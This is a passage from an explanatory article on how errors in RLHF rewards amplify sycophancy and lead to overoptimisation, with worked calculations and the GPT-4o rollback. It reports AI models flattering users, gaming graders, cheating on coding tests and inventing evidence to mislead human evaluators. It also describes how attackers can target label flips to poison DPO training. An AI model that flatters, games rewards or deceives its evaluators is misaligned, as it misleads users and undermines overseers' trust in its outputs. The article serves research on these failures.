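| 4 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

The annotators' bias is the same in every row. It is a systematic error in direction, because most labels on these pairs favour the worse answer. The dataset could still look good overall. If such pairs make up 5% of the data and every other label is correct, 97% of the labels are right.

### The covariance result

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this calculation. Take any behaviour, and give each answer a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if it doesn't. For each prompt:

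change in frequency = covariance of the behaviour and e^(β × reward) ÷ average of e^(β × reward)

Both quantities are calculated over the starting policy's answers. Training weights each answer by e^(β × reward), and the covariance is positive if answers with the behaviour have a higher average weight than the rest.

At β = 4, agreeing answers in the example have a weight of 7.39 and correcting answers a weight of 1, so the average weight is 2.92. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is p × (1 − p) × the difference in average weight, where p is the starting frequency. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.39 = 1.34. Dividing by 2.92 gives an increase of 0.46, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 76%.

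The result applies to verbosity and false confidence as well as sycophancy. Training amplifies such a behaviour if it is more common among the answers with high weights, even if nobody deliberately rewards it.

The factor p × (1 − p) is small when the starting policy rarely agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but that is true only at low optimisation pressure. If the policy starts at 1% agreement instead of 30%, agreement rises to only 1.6% at β = 1 but to 60% at β = 10.

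When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the formula simplifies to:

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

Gentle training makes a policy more sycophantic if agreeing answers score higher on average, which is the mean-gap condition. In the example, the increase at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about one percentage point.

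### A few very high scores

Under stronger optimisation, average scores are a poor guide because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Suppose a reward model gives every correcting answer a score of 1, 99% of agreeing answers a score of 0, and the other 1% of agreeing answers, which are unusually warm and confident, a score of 5. Correcting answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.05, and gentle training works as intended, reducing agreement from 30% to 22% at β = 0.5. But at β = 2, agreement rises from 30% to 93%.

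A developer who tried gentle training first would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy. The model orders 99% of the pairs of agreeing and correcting answers correctly. Its mistakes on the other 1% are errors of direction, but they are dangerous because of their size. If the agreeing answers in those pairs scored 1.5 instead of 5, the order would still be wrong, but agreement at β = 2 would fall to about 6%.

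Shapira and colleagues' own worked example is the opposite case, where the rare high scores are among the answers that correct the user. In that example, gentle training increases sycophancy and strong training reduces it.

### From annotators to rewards

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to the labels using pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. They calculate the log odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average these over all pairs. If the data are unlimited and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the model fits only roughly, the average still predicts the sign of the gap, as long as the average is large enough compared with the errors in the fit.

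The average log odds can favour correction even when most labels favour agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 62% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 0.5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of comparisons, but their average log odds are −0.08. By the mean-gap condition, training should reduce sycophancy, but it does so only while β is below about 0.06, because training soon eliminates the dangerous answers and then favours the ordinary agreeing ones. At β = 4, agreement rises from 30% to 74%.

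Including users from both sides of a debate doesn't remove this bias. Annotators who like agreement may favour one answer when the user believes a claim and the opposite answer when the user rejects it. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, even though the dataset as a whole favours neither side.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is most likely to share the misconception. They didn't test this, but it would be a concern for any company that trains on its users' ratings. Malicious annotators could do even more damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses simple policies in which flipping a pair's label shifts the DPO gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training. An attacker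 can therefore work out in advance which pairs have the most impact and concentrate the flips there.

### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then had the reward models score them.

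On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no safer. The instructions to support the user may also have produced more encouraging prose, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for style.

The researchers next had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of answers on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and fell on the others. The measured gap predicted the direction of the change, but they used only mean gaps, so they couldn't tell how often a few extreme scores reverse that direction. They also found that an 8-billion-parameter model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

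### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising is:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one.

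The penalty controls how often a policy agrees, but not how warm or confident its agreeing answers are. In the example with a few very high scores, the penalty at β = 2 would be 1.7, and agreement would stay at 30%. But the unusually warm and confident answers would make up more than 99% of the agreeing answers, up from 1%. The policy's sycophantic answers would probably be more persuasive, even though it would agree no more often.

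A developer also needs a way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing the best of several answers.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

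The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which is an error of direction. There was also an error of size if, as the company believed, the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights can reverse which answers the combined reward favours, even if the signals stay the same. Suppose sycophantic answers score 0.4 lower than honest ones on the main signal and 0.6 higher in users' ratings. With weights of 70% and 30%, the combined reward is 0.1 higher for honest answers. With equal weights, it is 0.1 higher for sycophantic ones. If 30% of answers are sycophantic at the start and β = 10, optimising the first reward lowers that share to 14%, while optimising the second raises it to 54%.

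OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. But the trial relied on users' approval, including thumbs-up ratings, so it shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It decided to trust the positive signals and later called that decision wrong.

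### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model can become misleading even when every label is right. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and then optimised a policy against each one.

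As training went on, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. This is reward overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward followed:

- best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The second returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the fitted formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

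Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score one point higher are then half a point better on average, however high the scores go, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even when extra length no longer helps. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the fall must involve the reward model ranking some pairs of answers in the wrong direction, even though the labels contained no such errors.

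Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward available at a given distance from that policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

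More recently, Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. If utilities follow a bell curve, the best of those answers is at most about √(2 × log(2M)) standard deviations above average. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Once K passes roughly log(2M), moving further can't raise the limit on the gain and makes overoptimisation more likely. Increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would justify a KL divergence only about one and a half times as large, even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt.

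Training directly on pairs doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used in place of true reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Fresh comparisons and old mistakes

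A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's answers, but it has to score the answers of a policy that keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't solve this. If the network can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that works best on the starting policy's answers. After the policy changes, a different approximation would work better. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead, because the benchmark's answers may differ from those the policy now gives.

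Developers can collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model. Assuming that a and b stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds adds b × d × log k to the true reward.

New comparisons don't help if the annotators keep making the same mistake. In the first example, suppose each round has β = 1 and starts from the previous round's policy. If annotators still favour agreement 62% of the time, the share of agreeing answers goes from 30% to 41% after one round, 54% after two, 76% after four and 98% after ten. Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 10. If every round instead restarted from the original policy, the share would stay at 41%.

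Most experiments can't detect the effects of consistent human bias. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large reward model in place of annotators and treats its scores as the truth. This set-up can show whether new data corrects the smaller reward model's errors, but the labels contain no human bias that could carry over from one round to the next.

A reward doesn't always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using a judge's probability that each answer was correct as the reward. It compared these rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in a run. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This error in the size of the reward was small and steady, and the paper found no reward hacking. However, the run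 was short and the questions had definite answers. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Persuading the evaluators

Human evaluators may also become less reliable as the policy changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers about stories, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

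| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stories, reward trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely made the answers more accurate. With the reward trained for the task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about stories before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards, and their judgements ended up less accurate than random guessing. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

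Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up caused much of this effect. The reward models for the story task never saw the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it against the text. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

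They repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, the full stories and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. They didn't test the newer model and the new prompt separately, so it isn't clear which of the two made the difference. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study.

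Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the judge enough information. They are more relevant to tasks that nobody can check properly. If a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones but likes confident arguments, the reward consistently favours only persuasion. That is the wrong direction, and the error becomes harder to notice as training succeeds. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

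### Cheating that spreads

The covariance formula treats each prompt separately, so a biased reward on one prompt has no effect on another. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns on one task can appear on others.

Researchers at OpenAI tested for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks under a weak grader with one that a strong grader kept from cheating. They also compared GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating with GPT-4o trained on examples without it. The weak grader got the direction of the preference wrong only for programs that passed its checks without doing what the task required.

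The researchers then used three datasets to test whether the models were more willing to deceive, a behaviour that the coding reward had never measured. They report that learning to cheat caused some misaligned behaviour, and describe the results as "suggestive evidence" that cheating can be an early warning of wider problems. A developer who looked only for cheating on code could miss the other misaligned behaviour.
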